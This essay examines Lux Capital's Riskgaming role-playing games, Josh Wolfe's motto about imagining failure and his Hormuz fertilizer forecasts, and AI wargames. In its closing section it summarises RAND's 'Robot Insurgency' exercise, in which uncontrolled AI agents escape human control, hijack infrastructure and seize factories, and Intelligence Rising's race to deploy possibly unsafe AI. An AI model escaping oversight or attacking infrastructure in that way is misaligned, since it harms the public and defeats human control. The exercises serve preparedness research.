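# Lux Capital's Riskgaming program and Josh Wolfe's thinking about technological risk

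## What is Riskgaming, and why does a venture capital firm run it?

Riskgaming is a series of role-playing strategy games that Lux Capital, a venture capital firm in New York, has run since early 2023, along with a newsletter and a podcast. Each game, or scenario, puts players in an invented situation, such as a hurricane wrecking a naval shipyard, AI-made fake videos circulating before a presidential election, or the Pentagon struggling to keep pace with AI companies. Each player gets a character with its own goals and has to bargain with the others. Senators, admirals, chief executives and startup founders have all played.

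The firm's co-founder, Josh Wolfe, likes to say that "failure comes from a failure to imagine failure," and a program for rehearsing crises fits that motto well. Yet Wolfe doubts that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power over its future. Knowing what the games are and whom they serve makes it easier to judge whether these two attitudes are compatible.

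### Lux, Wolfe and Crichton

Lux was founded in 2000. Its founders looked for opportunities in science and technology "that others find too hard, too early, or too confusing," in the firm's words, quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Lux*. In January 2026, Lux closed its ninth and largest fund, at $1.5 billion, with plans to back more companies in breakthrough science and national security, according to Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026). The firm now has 44 people managing $7 billion, according to Lux Capital's *Announcing Lux Ventures IX*.

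Lux was one of the first investors in Anduril, a weapons maker, and has invested in Hugging Face, which runs a website where anyone can download AI models. So the firm has a financial interest in how governments buy military technology and in how freely AI models may circulate.

Wolfe grew up in Coney Island, Brooklyn, and is known, according to Praying for Exits' *Conversations*, for reading widely and being very vocal about the future he expects. He told Fortune in 2018 that he looks for companies that seem to come out of science fiction, because the gap between "sci-fi" and "sci-fact" is shrinking. Invented futures are clearly useful to an investor who thinks this way.

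Danny Crichton, who built the games, came from journalism. He had been managing editor of the technology news site TechCrunch, a correspondent in Seoul and, earlier, a venture investor, according to his Lux Capital biography, *Danny Crichton*. He lives with about 650 board games in 600 square feet.

### From one scenario to a catalogue

Crichton wrote the first scenario, "Hampton at the Cross-Roads," during a two-month break in the firm's newsletter, and previewed the program in January 2023 in Lux Capital's *Lux Riskgaming Initiative*. By then he had run the game three times in the office with friends. The early versions used handwritten documents and bad pictures from an image generator, and founders arrived without knowing what they had agreed to.

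Lux Capital launched Riskgaming publicly in April 2024 and put the full kit for "Hampton at the Cross-Roads" online. By then, Crichton had four scenarios, and hundreds of people had played. Besides the shipyard game, the scenarios covered the ethics of doing business in China, AI and election security ("DeepFaked and DeepSixed"), and AI and national security ("No Man's Land"). The newsletter changed its name from "Securities" to "Riskgaming."

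Later games included "Powering Up," designed by Ian Curtiss, about the Chinese electric-vehicle industry. Laurence Pevsner, then the director of programming, helped run "Experimental Automata," a biotechnology scenario, in Los Angeles and at the British embassy in Washington in early 2025, according to Lux Capital's *Thanks LA and DC plus USAID*. Two more games followed later that year. In "Gray Matter," players trade information and decide whether to publish it or keep it to themselves. In "Southwest Silicon," also by Curtiss, nine characters compete over water as chip factories arrive in Arizona. Crichton called the operation "a game studio and policy shop" in Riskgaming's *Behind the scenes of our new scenario, Southwest Silicon*.

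In an October 2025 podcast episode (Riskgaming, 2025), Crichton and Pevsner previewed games on urban automation, critical minerals, university research funding, the security of civil infrastructure and the future of international development institutions. The team tested another scenario, "Flagship Down," in March 2026. Lux Capital's website lists both men as research partners and Crichton as editor-in-chief of everything the firm publishes.

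### What Riskgaming takes from wargames

Crichton traces his games to military wargames. In the nineteenth century, the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame") to help officers and soldiers understand battlefield maneuvers. The Pentagon and the Naval War College later made such games routine. A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions for competing sides and face the results. Crichton takes "war" to mean competition, and in the 2023 preview he proposed applying the method to healthcare, schooling and semiconductors.

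A tabletop exercise, by contrast, is a guided discussion in which officials or managers talk through an imagined crisis, typically in their own jobs and as one team. Nobody has to win, and a participant can get through it by agreeing with others. In Lux Capital's *Riskgaming against a world on fire*, Crichton complains that group discussion offers camaraderie but little "strategic solitude." He wants a player to face an unfamiliar problem alone and improvise, with a few facts and a time limit.

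His scenarios force this by giving each character their own incentives: politicians want votes, chief executives want a higher share price, and journalists want attention. Players can talk and trade freely but choose their actions separately, according to Lux Capital's *Riskgaming*. The scenarios have no model answer.

Crichton makes the same complaint about traditional wargames, but it is less convincing there because a commander in a two-sided wargame also has to make decisions under pressure without knowing what the opponent will do. Riskgaming mostly changes the source of conflict. Its players may nominally be on the same side, unlike the opponents in Kriegsspiel, but their careers, budgets and grudges set them against each other.

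### The shipyard game

"Hampton at the Cross-Roads" shows this best. It is set in 2024, after Hurricane Helen has devastated Hampton Roads, the Virginia harbor region where the Navy has some of its most important facilities. The storm has paralyzed local bases and severely damaged the aircraft carrier John F. Kennedy at a time of tension with China. Players must decide whether to invest heavily in new carriers, which would help the regional economy, or to scale back because of cost and climate change. Crichton's 2023 preview centered on the Norfolk Naval Shipyard, a real, flood-prone Navy yard, but Lux's published game centers on a yard owned by a fictional contractor, Griffith Barrett Industries.

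The private character sheets that Lux Capital supplies with the kit give the six players these aims and means:

| Character | What the character wants | What the character has |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor Wallace of Newport News | Reelection, defeat for Representative Chase, a strong union | $500,000 in campaign money each scene |
| Representative Chase | Reelection, defeat for the mayor, a small union | $2.5 million each scene from a political fund |
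| Brewer, the contractor's CEO | A rising share price, a weaker union president | $100 million for the whole game; control over the size of the workforce |
| Carmichael, a newsletter writer | Subscribers | Three articles each scene, for or against anyone |
| McKinley, the union president | More members, political friends | $2 million at the start, then $200 per member each scene |
| Admiral Reid | A carrier deal, promotion to chairman of the Joint Chiefs | A request to Congress for zero to three carriers; three press officers |

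Under the rules, these aims conflict. The more carriers Reid requests, the less likely Congress is to approve the deal, and the admiral would rather have an approved deal with no carriers than a failed one. Brewer can spend the company's money, but spending lowers the share price, and Brewer's job depends on that price. The president wants most of the shipyard's jobs to be union jobs, so Reid needs a union majority, which Brewer is trying to prevent. Brewer has hinted at a board seat for the admiral.

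Union dues can shift the balance considerably. The Pentagon generally expects 10,000 workers per carrier, so a two-carrier yard might employ 20,000 people. If half of them joined the union, McKinley would receive $2 million a scene in dues, four times the mayor's income and nearly as much as the representative's.

Margaux MacColl, a reporter for The Information, played the union president shortly before the launch. In the passage of her article that Lux Capital reprinted, she spends much of the evening trying to get Mike Koscinski, a software engineer playing the congressman, to accept $2 million in return for supporting more union jobs after the hurricane. She thinks they have an agreement, but then he goes into a closed-door meeting with the CEO, her sworn enemy. When he comes out, he reassures her that he has refused to back job cuts: "They wanted me to go scorched earth, and I said, 'No,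 sir!'"

The character sheets show why MacColl had such a hard evening. Two million dollars is all the money the union starts with, and the representative collects more than that every scene. He also has private instructions to keep the union small, and he counts the CEO as a strong ally. MacColl was offering him a modest sum to work against his own interests, which she hadn't seen, and she had no way to hold him to his word.

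Crichton says the game has no right answers and that each of the roughly 16 teams he has watched found strategies no earlier team had tried. But the kit's spreadsheet turns decisions into scores, and the game's designer has already decided how investors punish spending and how Congress responds to an ambitious request. Players therefore improvise within his view of defense politics. He names the books behind it, Michael Klare's on the Pentagon and climate change and Michael Fabey's on shipyard workers, so a skeptical player can check his sources.

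### Intuition, empathy and the case against control

In Lux Capital's 2023 preview, Crichton wrote that "scenarios don't provide answers, but rather offer something far more valuable: intuition," meaning a feel for tradeoffs that a memo cannot give. He doesn't promise forecasts or recommendations. He says the games also offer empathy, an understanding of why other people decide as they do. In the game on AI and national security, generals and admirals took over early-stage startups while technology executives negotiated the Pentagon's annual budget, and each side pointed out the other's obvious mistakes.

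What he has seen during the games is good evidence that people throw themselves into their roles, some within ten minutes. He offers no evidence on whether an admiral deals differently with a startup six months later. And if every team finds a new path through the same crisis, the outcome of any one session is a poor guide to what would really happen.

The manifesto ties the games to a wider view of society. Crichton describes supply chains, capital, labor, transport and government as networks that adjust to one another, so nobody can see the whole. Slogans such as "Take Back Control" and "Build More Factories" falsely imply that somebody can. A factory needs suppliers, investors, skilled workers, roads, power and water, and in his account it appears where an entrepreneur finds those things together, regardless of what a leader has decreed. He calls this emergent order, a pattern that arises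 from many separate decisions without anyone designing it. Crichton asks his readers to accept this, give up the wish for control, and look for places where a well-chosen action can still change something. He cites the hundreds of millions of packages delivered every day and the tens of millions of people who fly and land without incident as proof that the arrangement works.

The flights are an awkward example for Crichton's argument because air traffic controllers direct them, regulators certify the aircraft and pilots, and investigators turn crashes into new rules. His first game is awkward too, since its shipyard depends on orders from Congress. His argument does support the narrower claim that a plan will probably fail if it ignores what the people carrying it out want, and the shipyard game demonstrates this well. The argument gives much less reason to think that central rules are useless.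 Crichton himself writes that "it all (mostly) works," and how reassuring that is depends on whether anyone can fix the exceptions.

### What Lux gets out of it

The most obvious benefit is the people the games bring together. Players before the launch included combatant commanders, members of Congress, heads of federal agencies, state election chiefs, think tank presidents and board members of Fortune 500 companies, and Lux had them play alongside startup founders. Mike Bloomberg and his team partnered with Lux on the AI and national security game.

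Senator Mark Warner of Virginia took a role in "DeepFaked and DeepSixed" when Lux ran it in New York and Washington for 100 players, as Lux Capital's *Introducing our new scenario DeepFaked and DeepSixed* reports. Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also spoke at the firm's 2024 AI summit. Lux presents these evenings as education, and they may well be that, but they also help the firm, an early investor in Anduril, get to know the people who oversee and command the American military in a pleasant setting. Lux also uses the games to entertain its existing circle. At a Lux retreat in Napa, guests could play the shipyard scenario or blend wine and make cheese, according to Lux Capital's *Napa Nights*.

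Lux also says Riskgaming helps it invest, a claim in some tension with Crichton's modesty about answers. Its letter to investors for the third quarter of 2024, *Lux Q3 2024 Report*, describes Riskgaming as a tool of "deliberative foresight" for building its portfolio and analyzing risk. The main example is the scenario on electric vehicles and China's growing dominance in making them, which the firm credits with informing its investment thesis on resilient supply chains and domestic manufacturing. This is plausible, since a game can easily draw an investor's attention to a dependence on Chinese suppliers. Lux claims only that the insights informed its thinking, and doesn't tie any particular investment to them.

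In the same letter, Lux also credits Riskgaming with having "highlighted a structural shift toward a rising cost of capital." Lux says it responded to this shift with four new strategies, including a program for starting companies out of research laboratories. None of the scenarios mentioned in the letter is about interest rates or the cost of capital. "Riskgaming" here seems to mean the firm's general habit of thinking about risk, and the letter is weak evidence that anyone learned about the cost of capital by playing a game.

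## What does "failure comes from a failure to imagine failure" mean, and is it true?

Josh Wolfe's motto means that managing risk requires working out how a venture could fail while there is still time to act. He was using the phrase by 2018, in his first appearance on an investing podcast, according to the notes to a later episode, Capital Allocators' *Josh Wolfe & Brett McGurk* (2025). In another podcast interview, Farnam Street's *Josh Wolfe*, he said that venture capital is a "cheerleader business" that promotes companies likely to fail, so somebody has to ask in private what could go wrong with each one, then put time, talent and money into preventing it. When he joins a board, he tells the chief executive that he wants the bad news because he can only applaud good news.

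Wolfe discussed the idea in more personal terms in *Learn to Imagine Failure* (2023), a Stanford eCorner talk. He called himself "very negative" and said he grew up expecting bad things because that made them easier to cope with. He also disputed the idea that founders love risk, saying most are "risk killers" who find a risk and try to get rid of it. People joke that his co-founder Peter Hébert invented the airplane and Wolfe the parachute, because Hébert wonders how much money a company might make while Wolfe wonders how it will all go wrong.

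By 2026 Wolfe was applying the motto to wars, harvests and stock markets, over which a venture capitalist has far less influence than over a startup. An investor on a startup's board can press it to line up a second supplier but can't reopen a shipping lane.

### From worry to plan

Wolfe's interviews and predictions together imply a method, though he doesn't set it out as a procedure. Suppose a startup makes surgical robots and buys all its motors from one factory. An investor first imagines that the company has run out of robots to sell, then traces the failure back to the factory. The investor next estimates the odds that the factory will close and the size of the loss if it does, because no company can afford to guard against everything. Finally, the company removes the cause by finding a second factory, or prepares for a closure by storing motors.

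Rating likelihood and impact separately allows unlikely events onto the list. Wolfe is especially interested in what he calls a "lower probability, high magnitude outcome," which probably won't happen but would matter enormously if it did.

Wolfe's method ends in a repair or a precaution, which can be worthwhile even if the failure never happens. Forecasting instead produces a probability that others can later check against events. Wolfe is cynical about people but expects technology to keep improving life, which distinguishes him from a plain pessimist, who expects failure and may do nothing about it.

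The motto most closely resembles the premortem, in which a team imagines, before starting, that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularized it, wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future* (1989), an experimental paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, but it doesn't support so strong a claim.

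Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. Whether the event was past or future made little difference, but certainty had a large effect. People gave longer explanations, with a higher share of concrete incidents, for events that were certain. A second experiment indicated that certainty affected the kind of explanation people chose, rather than the time they spent on it. The researchers had no list of true causes to check the explanations against, so "correctly" is Klein's addition.

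In a later experiment that was closer to practice, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. They found that a premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. Lowering confidence is useful if planners are overconfident, as they often are, but the result doesn't show that anyone's plan got better.

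The 1989 result suggests a small improvement to Wolfe's method, which is to ask "How's this all gonna fail?", as he did at Stanford, rather than what could possibly go wrong. People became more specific when the failure was treated as certain, and only the Stanford wording treats it that way.

### The strait and the strongman

Wolfe's most ambitious use of the motto concerns the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. MarineLink's *Iran Ties Hormuz Reopening to US Concessions* (2026) recounts that Iran blocked the strait in response to American and Israeli attacks that began in late February 2026. In a letter to investors that spring, Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2026 Report* (2026), Wolfe argued that markets were wrongly treating the blockade as an oil story. By his figures, 30 percent of the world's fertilizer trade and half of its seaborne sulfur pass through the strait. Factories turn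 sulfur into sulfuric acid, which is used to make phosphate fertilizer for the next season's crop. A farmer who misses the planting window can't make up for it later. Wolfe added a 70 percent chance of El Niño, a Pacific warming that disrupts harvests, and warned of bread riots and falling governments.

In a June interview with Fortune, Garfinkle's *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe's limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions* (2026), Wolfe set the crisis in Europe instead. He suggested that fertilizer scarcity might cause a food crisis on the continent's periphery, perhaps in Macedonia or Bulgaria. Migration would add to the strain, the EU would fall into an economic crisis, the currency and markets would drop, and the panic would help a far-right strongman rise. He put the odds at about 10 percent.

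The story is gripping, and each step seems to lead naturally to the next, but the whole story comes true only if every step happens. The table multiplies the probabilities of the steps together, once for a cautious set and once for a generous one. Both sets are invented, and each row assumes that the rows above it have come true.

| Step | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer stays scarce through a planting season | 80% | 90% |
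| The scarcity causes a food crisis on Europe's periphery | 30% | 50% |
| Hunger and migration push the EU into an economic crisis | 30% | 50% |
| Currency and markets fall far enough to cause panic | 50% | 70% |
| A far-right strongman rises as a result | 40% | 60% |
| **All five** | **about 1.4%** | **about 9%** |

To reach 10 percent, the five steps need probabilities averaging about 63 percent. That seems high to me for a food crisis in Bulgaria, which normally exports much of its wheat.

 

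Wolfe may also have meant his 10 percent to cover only the food crisis, in which case the strongman at the end is much less likely than that.

People tend to overlook this arithmetic when a scenario is detailed. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year, in an experiment described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was higher, at 0.47 percent against 0.14 percent, even though relations would be suspended in every case where the longer scenario came true. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the error of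 judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

The same logic also supports Wolfe. A strongman could come to power in many other ways, so that outcome is more likely than this particular story. A government worried about a strongman would do better to protect its courts and elections than to focus on fertilizer.

Wolfe told Garfinkle that he shares the hypothesis with intelligence professionals hoping they will refute it, but they have instead told him that Europe's next strongman is already alive and waiting. Their answer is chilling, as he says, but it concerns only the last step of the hypothesis. They also didn't know whether the man was 35 or 55, and such a vague prediction is very hard to disprove.

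### What stockpiles hide

The stronger part of Wolfe's argument concerns buffers, the stocks that keep a system running when deliveries fall. He thinks people misread them, because what looks like resilience may be "inventory silently drawn down."

Suppose a country uses one shipload of fertilizer a day and has 90 in storage. A blockade halves deliveries, so the country takes half a shipload a day from its stores. For 180 days farmers get everything they ask for, and anyone watching only sales sees no problem. On day 181 the supply drops by half, although the blockade hasn't changed.

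This is a good reason to measure inventories as well as sales and prices. But traders watch inventories too, and often bid prices up long before a warehouse is empty. Inventories also give buyers time to find another supplier. If calm prices count as a sign of hidden trouble, they can never count against the theory, so a fair test has to measure what is left in storage.

### What has happened since

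The first step of the scenario has largely come true. The United States and Iran reached an interim deal in June, but it collapsed in July, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reported that tankers were still hitting mines at the start of December, though Gulf oil exports in November remained above 80 percent of their pre-war level. Fertilizer has fared worse than oil. Shipments from the Gulf were still largely halted more than six months into the war, according to *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026).

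Wolfe was right to single out sulfur. By September, nitrogen fertilizer was returning to pre-war prices, but phosphate was still scarce and expensive because sulfur was in short supply, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026).

The food crisis Wolfe described has not reached Europe's edge. In AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN task force on fertilizer shipments, named Mozambique, Kenya, Sudan, Somalia, Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka as the countries under heavy pressure. Sudan's finance minister had told him that food prices there had doubled in six months. He warned that 45 million people may face severe food insecurity if farmers keep missing planting seasons. The danger is real, but it is falling first on poor countries in Africa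 and Asia, which Wolfe's European scenario leaves out.

The world's buffer of stored grain doesn't yet seem to be emptying. The UN's food agency, FAO (2026), expects a 2026 cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 percent below the previous year's but still slightly more than the 2,974 million tonnes it expects the world to use in 2026/27. Its food price index rose 5.4 percent in the year to November. Wolfe could fairly answer that the 2027 harvest is the real test. FAO reports that fertilizer and fuel costs are already discouraging planting in several major producing countries, and that South Africa's maize area could shrink by about 10 percent.

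His other forecast for 2026 and 2027 was that value investing, the practice of buying shares that look cheap, would recover. He expected a fall of 10 to 15 percent in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index to trigger the recovery, and he expected Warren Buffett, the most famous value investor, to die just as it happened, around the end of the year. Wolfe argued that index funds put most new savings into the largest companies and would sell those companies' shares just as mechanically when savers withdrew.

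Berkshire Hathaway announced Buffett's death, at 96, on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Wolfe's timing was good, but a man of Buffett's age has roughly a one-in-four chance of dying within a year. The next day, investors moved money from technology into health care and other value sectors, as Wolfe had predicted. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.37 percent, which The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) attributes to doubts about AI profits and pressure on the chipmaker Nvidia. That left the index less than 3 percent below its close on the day of the announcement. A few days of trading can't establish a lasting return to value investing, and Wolfe's forecast covers another year.

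### Disasters that people had rehearsed

Taken literally, the motto means that whenever people fail, it is because they did not imagine the failure. Some disasters fit this claim. The commission that investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination.

Hurricane Katrina doesn't fit this claim, because officials had imagined a similar disaster. In July 2004, some 300 of them met in Baton Rouge for an exercise about a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that sent water over the levees of New Orleans, forced more than a million people to leave and killed about 60,000. Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. The planners had known that many residents had no car, yet it took days for buses to reach the people stranded at the Superdome in any number. Follow-up work on the Pam plans had stalled, partly for lack of money. The exercise did some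 good, since Louisiana used medical staging sites planned during it. But the congressional committee that investigated the response called its report *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) and explicitly contrasted Katrina with September 11.

In Crimson Contagion, a federal exercise that ran from January to August 2019, officials simulated a flu from China that infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. According to a draft report that October, agencies were unsure who was in charge and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment quickly. Both problems returned with Covid-19 a few months later. Officials had little time to fix them, and a coronavirus isn't flu, so this is a weaker counterexample than Katrina, but the government had still imagined a deadly pandemic.

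The motto becomes a truism if any unimagined detail counts as a failure of imagination, because no disaster could then contradict it. A defender could reply that officials imagined the storm but not the missing buses, or the buses but not the unpaid bill. Some such detail will always turn up, especially in hindsight, when people find it hard to remember how uncertain things looked beforehand.

The saying holds up much better as a working habit. A list of famous disasters is a biased test of any precaution, because the failures that somebody imagined and prevented rarely make the news. Imagining failure takes a startup only an afternoon, and one cheap fix may save the company. The habit also lets doubters speak up in a business that rewards enthusiasm, which is the point of Wolfe's demand for bad news.

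Imagining failure works best when the people doing it can also act. Wolfe can act when he sits on a company's board. Lux's main preparation for a food crisis is cash. His letter describes uninvested money as the firm's biggest position, ready for whatever "dislocations" arise. That may protect Lux's investors, but it won't get fertilizer to a farmer in Nepal. Moreira da Silva's plan to send five fertilizer ships a day through the strait might. He has a system that could start moving them within seven to ten days, but in mid-November he was still asking Iran and the United States to let them through.

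## What counts as disaster in Riskgaming's AI games, and in those of existential-risk researchers?

In Riskgaming's two AI games, disaster means a president breaking his promises, a company failing to turn talent into profit, or an official failing to pass on a vital clue. In Intelligence Rising, a wargame that existential-risk researchers created, a company can switch on an unsafe AI and wipe out humanity. The RAND Corporation, a policy institute that isn't part of the existential-risk movement, runs exercises that fall in between. In one, AI agents have escaped human control and the players must advise the president.

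### A president who wants to fire everyone

In Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, television comedian Chuck Branner runs for president as a publicity stunt, promising to fire all federal employees, himself last, and replace them with AI. He wins, and now has four years to keep his word while reviving a weak economy and strengthening national security.

Five of the eight players run AI companies. Awesome.Ai belongs to a teenager whose product went viral among Fortnite players. BoldPrecision sells software to businesses and may have started too early. A former professor runs Caliber, which has superb engineers but hasn't found a way to make money. DarkLark knows how to sell to the government, though the money is in the private sector. EagerSource exists to support open-source software, and its founder once faced criminal charges after reporting a security flaw to a bank.

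The other three players work in Washington. A congressional liaison known as "The Machete" wants Congress to regain power from the White House. The budget director controls $6.1 trillion and believes in Branner's plan. A defense official has to keep the country safe without defying a popular president.

Crichton designed the game for a February 2024 meeting of senior officers, elected representatives, technology executives and policymakers. Mike Bloomberg, then chair of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, wanted to bring them together. The comedian Jared Logan played Branner. Crichton later remarked that Elon Musk and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, arrived a year later with "that very same aim." The comparison is a stretch, because DOGE pushed many federal workers out but never proposed running the government without any.

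Crichton lists seven tradeoffs that players must balance. Most would be familiar to any industry that sells to the Pentagon, such as commercial competition against cooperation, or long-term investment against short-term goals. One, "research safety versus technology capability improvement," is closer to the concerns of existential-risk researchers, but Lux's description of the game treats safety as one business cost among several. No character is an AI, and no AI has goals of its own. Branner uses "The AI Singularity," a phrase in the game's subtitle, as the name of a staffing plan. Futurists use the term for the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding.

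His plan resembles a danger that some existential-risk researchers take very seriously. A government with no employees would struggle to check what its AI systems were doing, or to take the work back if they did it badly. Humanity could lose control of its future this way even if no machine rebelled. The game starts this handover, but voters judge the results and can still vote Branner out.

### Fifty-four people with clues

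In Lux Capital's *DeepFaked and DeepSixed*, foreign adversaries, cybercriminals and hackers use AI as a weapon against an American election. It helps them tailor their lies to individual voters. The day before Crichton published the game in the fall of 2024, American agencies concluded that Russia was behind several fake videos circulating online.

The game takes place in an intelligence center at the White House, where 54 characters from government, business, nonprofits and international organizations hold different clues. Players walk around comparing notes and report any threat they think they have identified to the center's director. As a group, they gain points for real threats and lose points for false alarms. The first scene covers the run-up to Election Day, and the second covers the vote and its aftermath.

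In the two runs that October, New York scored 10.5 points and Washington 5.5. In an explanation that Lux Capital published with the scores, Crichton and Laurence Pevsner wrote that New York's players, mostly from technology and finance, included more "super-connectors," people who noticed when two strangers' clues belonged together and introduced the strangers to each other. Washington's players, they wrote, tended to look for information that suited their own characters. Some decided their clues were unimportant and kept quiet to avoid distracting others, so the group never learned crucial facts.

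The explanation is plausible, because small differences in how often people share what they know can have large effects. Suppose a group can detect a threat only if four people all mention their clues. If each does so 90 percent of the time, the group will find about two-thirds of such threats. At 75 percent, it will find only about one-third.

Still, two evenings can't establish that this is what happened. Lux didn't assign people to the rooms at random, so the groups may have differed in age, experience with games, or how many colleagues they already knew. Two full games would need 108 players and Lux had 100, so at least eight characters had no player of their own, and a missing character may have held an essential clue. A score of 5.5 points could also mean either that a room found few threats or that it found many and raised several false alarms. Both rooms did better in their second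 scene, so practice affects the score too.

A better test would mix the two crowds, divide them at random into rooms of equal size, and ask half the rooms to share every clue. If those rooms reliably won, Crichton would have good evidence that sharing matters in the game, but he would still need to show that it matters as much outside it. He gave every character essential clues, so a player who keeps quiet is nearly always making a mistake. A real intelligence center receives many useless tips, and an official who passes on all of them makes the important ones harder to find. Washington's players may have been following a habit that is sensible at work but hurts players in this game.

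Crichton also concludes that private companies should be more involved in election security and that there should be a reserve of cybersecurity experts, concentrated in the few counties likely to decide the result. These ideas are reasonable, but they depend on how American elections work, and neither score is much evidence for or against them.

### A game that humanity can lose

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing the game Intelligence Rising in 2017 to explore how advanced AI might arrive and to raise awareness of the catastrophes it could cause. They therefore intended to warn players about AI before they had any results from the game.

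Four teams play the main version. Two represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan, and decides what AI research to fund. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

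Research moves the teams toward "radically transformative AI," meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, the facilitator usually rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. If several teams deploy at once, each system gets its own roll, and one unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone.

This rule is why a race is so dangerous in the game. Suppose two companies each have a system with an 80 percent chance of being safe. If both deploy, the chance of a good ending is 80 percent of 80 percent, or 64 percent. If one holds back, that chance rises to 80 percent, but the company that held back loses the race, so each would prefer that the other wait.

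*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Its most striking finding is that no team ever delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players would have known about such concerns, since in at least 25 of the games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

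The finding probably overstates how reckless real executives would be. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, when waiting meant ending the game without winning. A real company that waits six months can still deploy afterwards. Players also knew that an unsafe system would lead only to an unhappy ending in the game. On the other hand, they chose to deploy even though no money or career depended on it.

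Stealing a rival's AI secrets was also among the most common moves. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players in a few games agreed to slow down or build the technology together, but somebody often cheated. Games tended to go better when governments cooperated early, or when players paused research well before anyone had a finished system. That fits with the failure to delay at the end, since stopping seems to be easier while nobody is about to win.

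Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, and wrote up what they remembered. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where that interest is especially common. Teams playing China generally took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, but most players were European or American, so their ideas about foreign governments may be unreliable.

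Some findings also follow from the rules. The designers had companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments usually fell behind. They made AI advance faster than they expected in reality, although they say that actual progress has since come surprisingly close. They call it unacceptable for humanity's survival to depend on a roll of the dice, but their own rules made it depend on one. The players' refusal to delay is more informative, because the rules allowed them to delay.

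### After control is lost

RAND calls its series "Day After AGI." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the president's top national security advisers, and a facilitator leads the discussion as the national security advisor. Crichton complains about this kind of tabletop exercise.

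The scenario closest to what existential-risk researchers fear is "Robot Insurgency." *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in the spring of 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hijacks vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

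The players' main difficulty was that the right response to one culprit could be disastrous if another was responsible. If China was behind the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a further move, perhaps against Taiwan. If AI agents were behind it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly do both, so players in every run wanted faster ways to trace an attack and a private line to Beijing for discussing rogue AI before any crisis. They also looked for precautions that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be infected.

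Once the players knew that the enemy was an AI, they had few good options. They proposed fighting back with measures ranging from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network, so the government might not be able to tell anyone about its plan. Some players wanted civilians to smash dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

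These are useful to have thought about, but the four runs are weak evidence of how an actual administration would behave. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organizations, and only one of the groups consisted entirely of current and former officials. The exercise also ends with advice to the president, so no one found out whether the proposals would have worked. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players the tools that earlier ones asked for, such as quick identification of the attacker, which should show whether those tools change players' decisions.

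RAND has since moved on to other disasters. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The scenario involves people misusing AI rather than AI rebelling. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members. RAND has run hundreds of such simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

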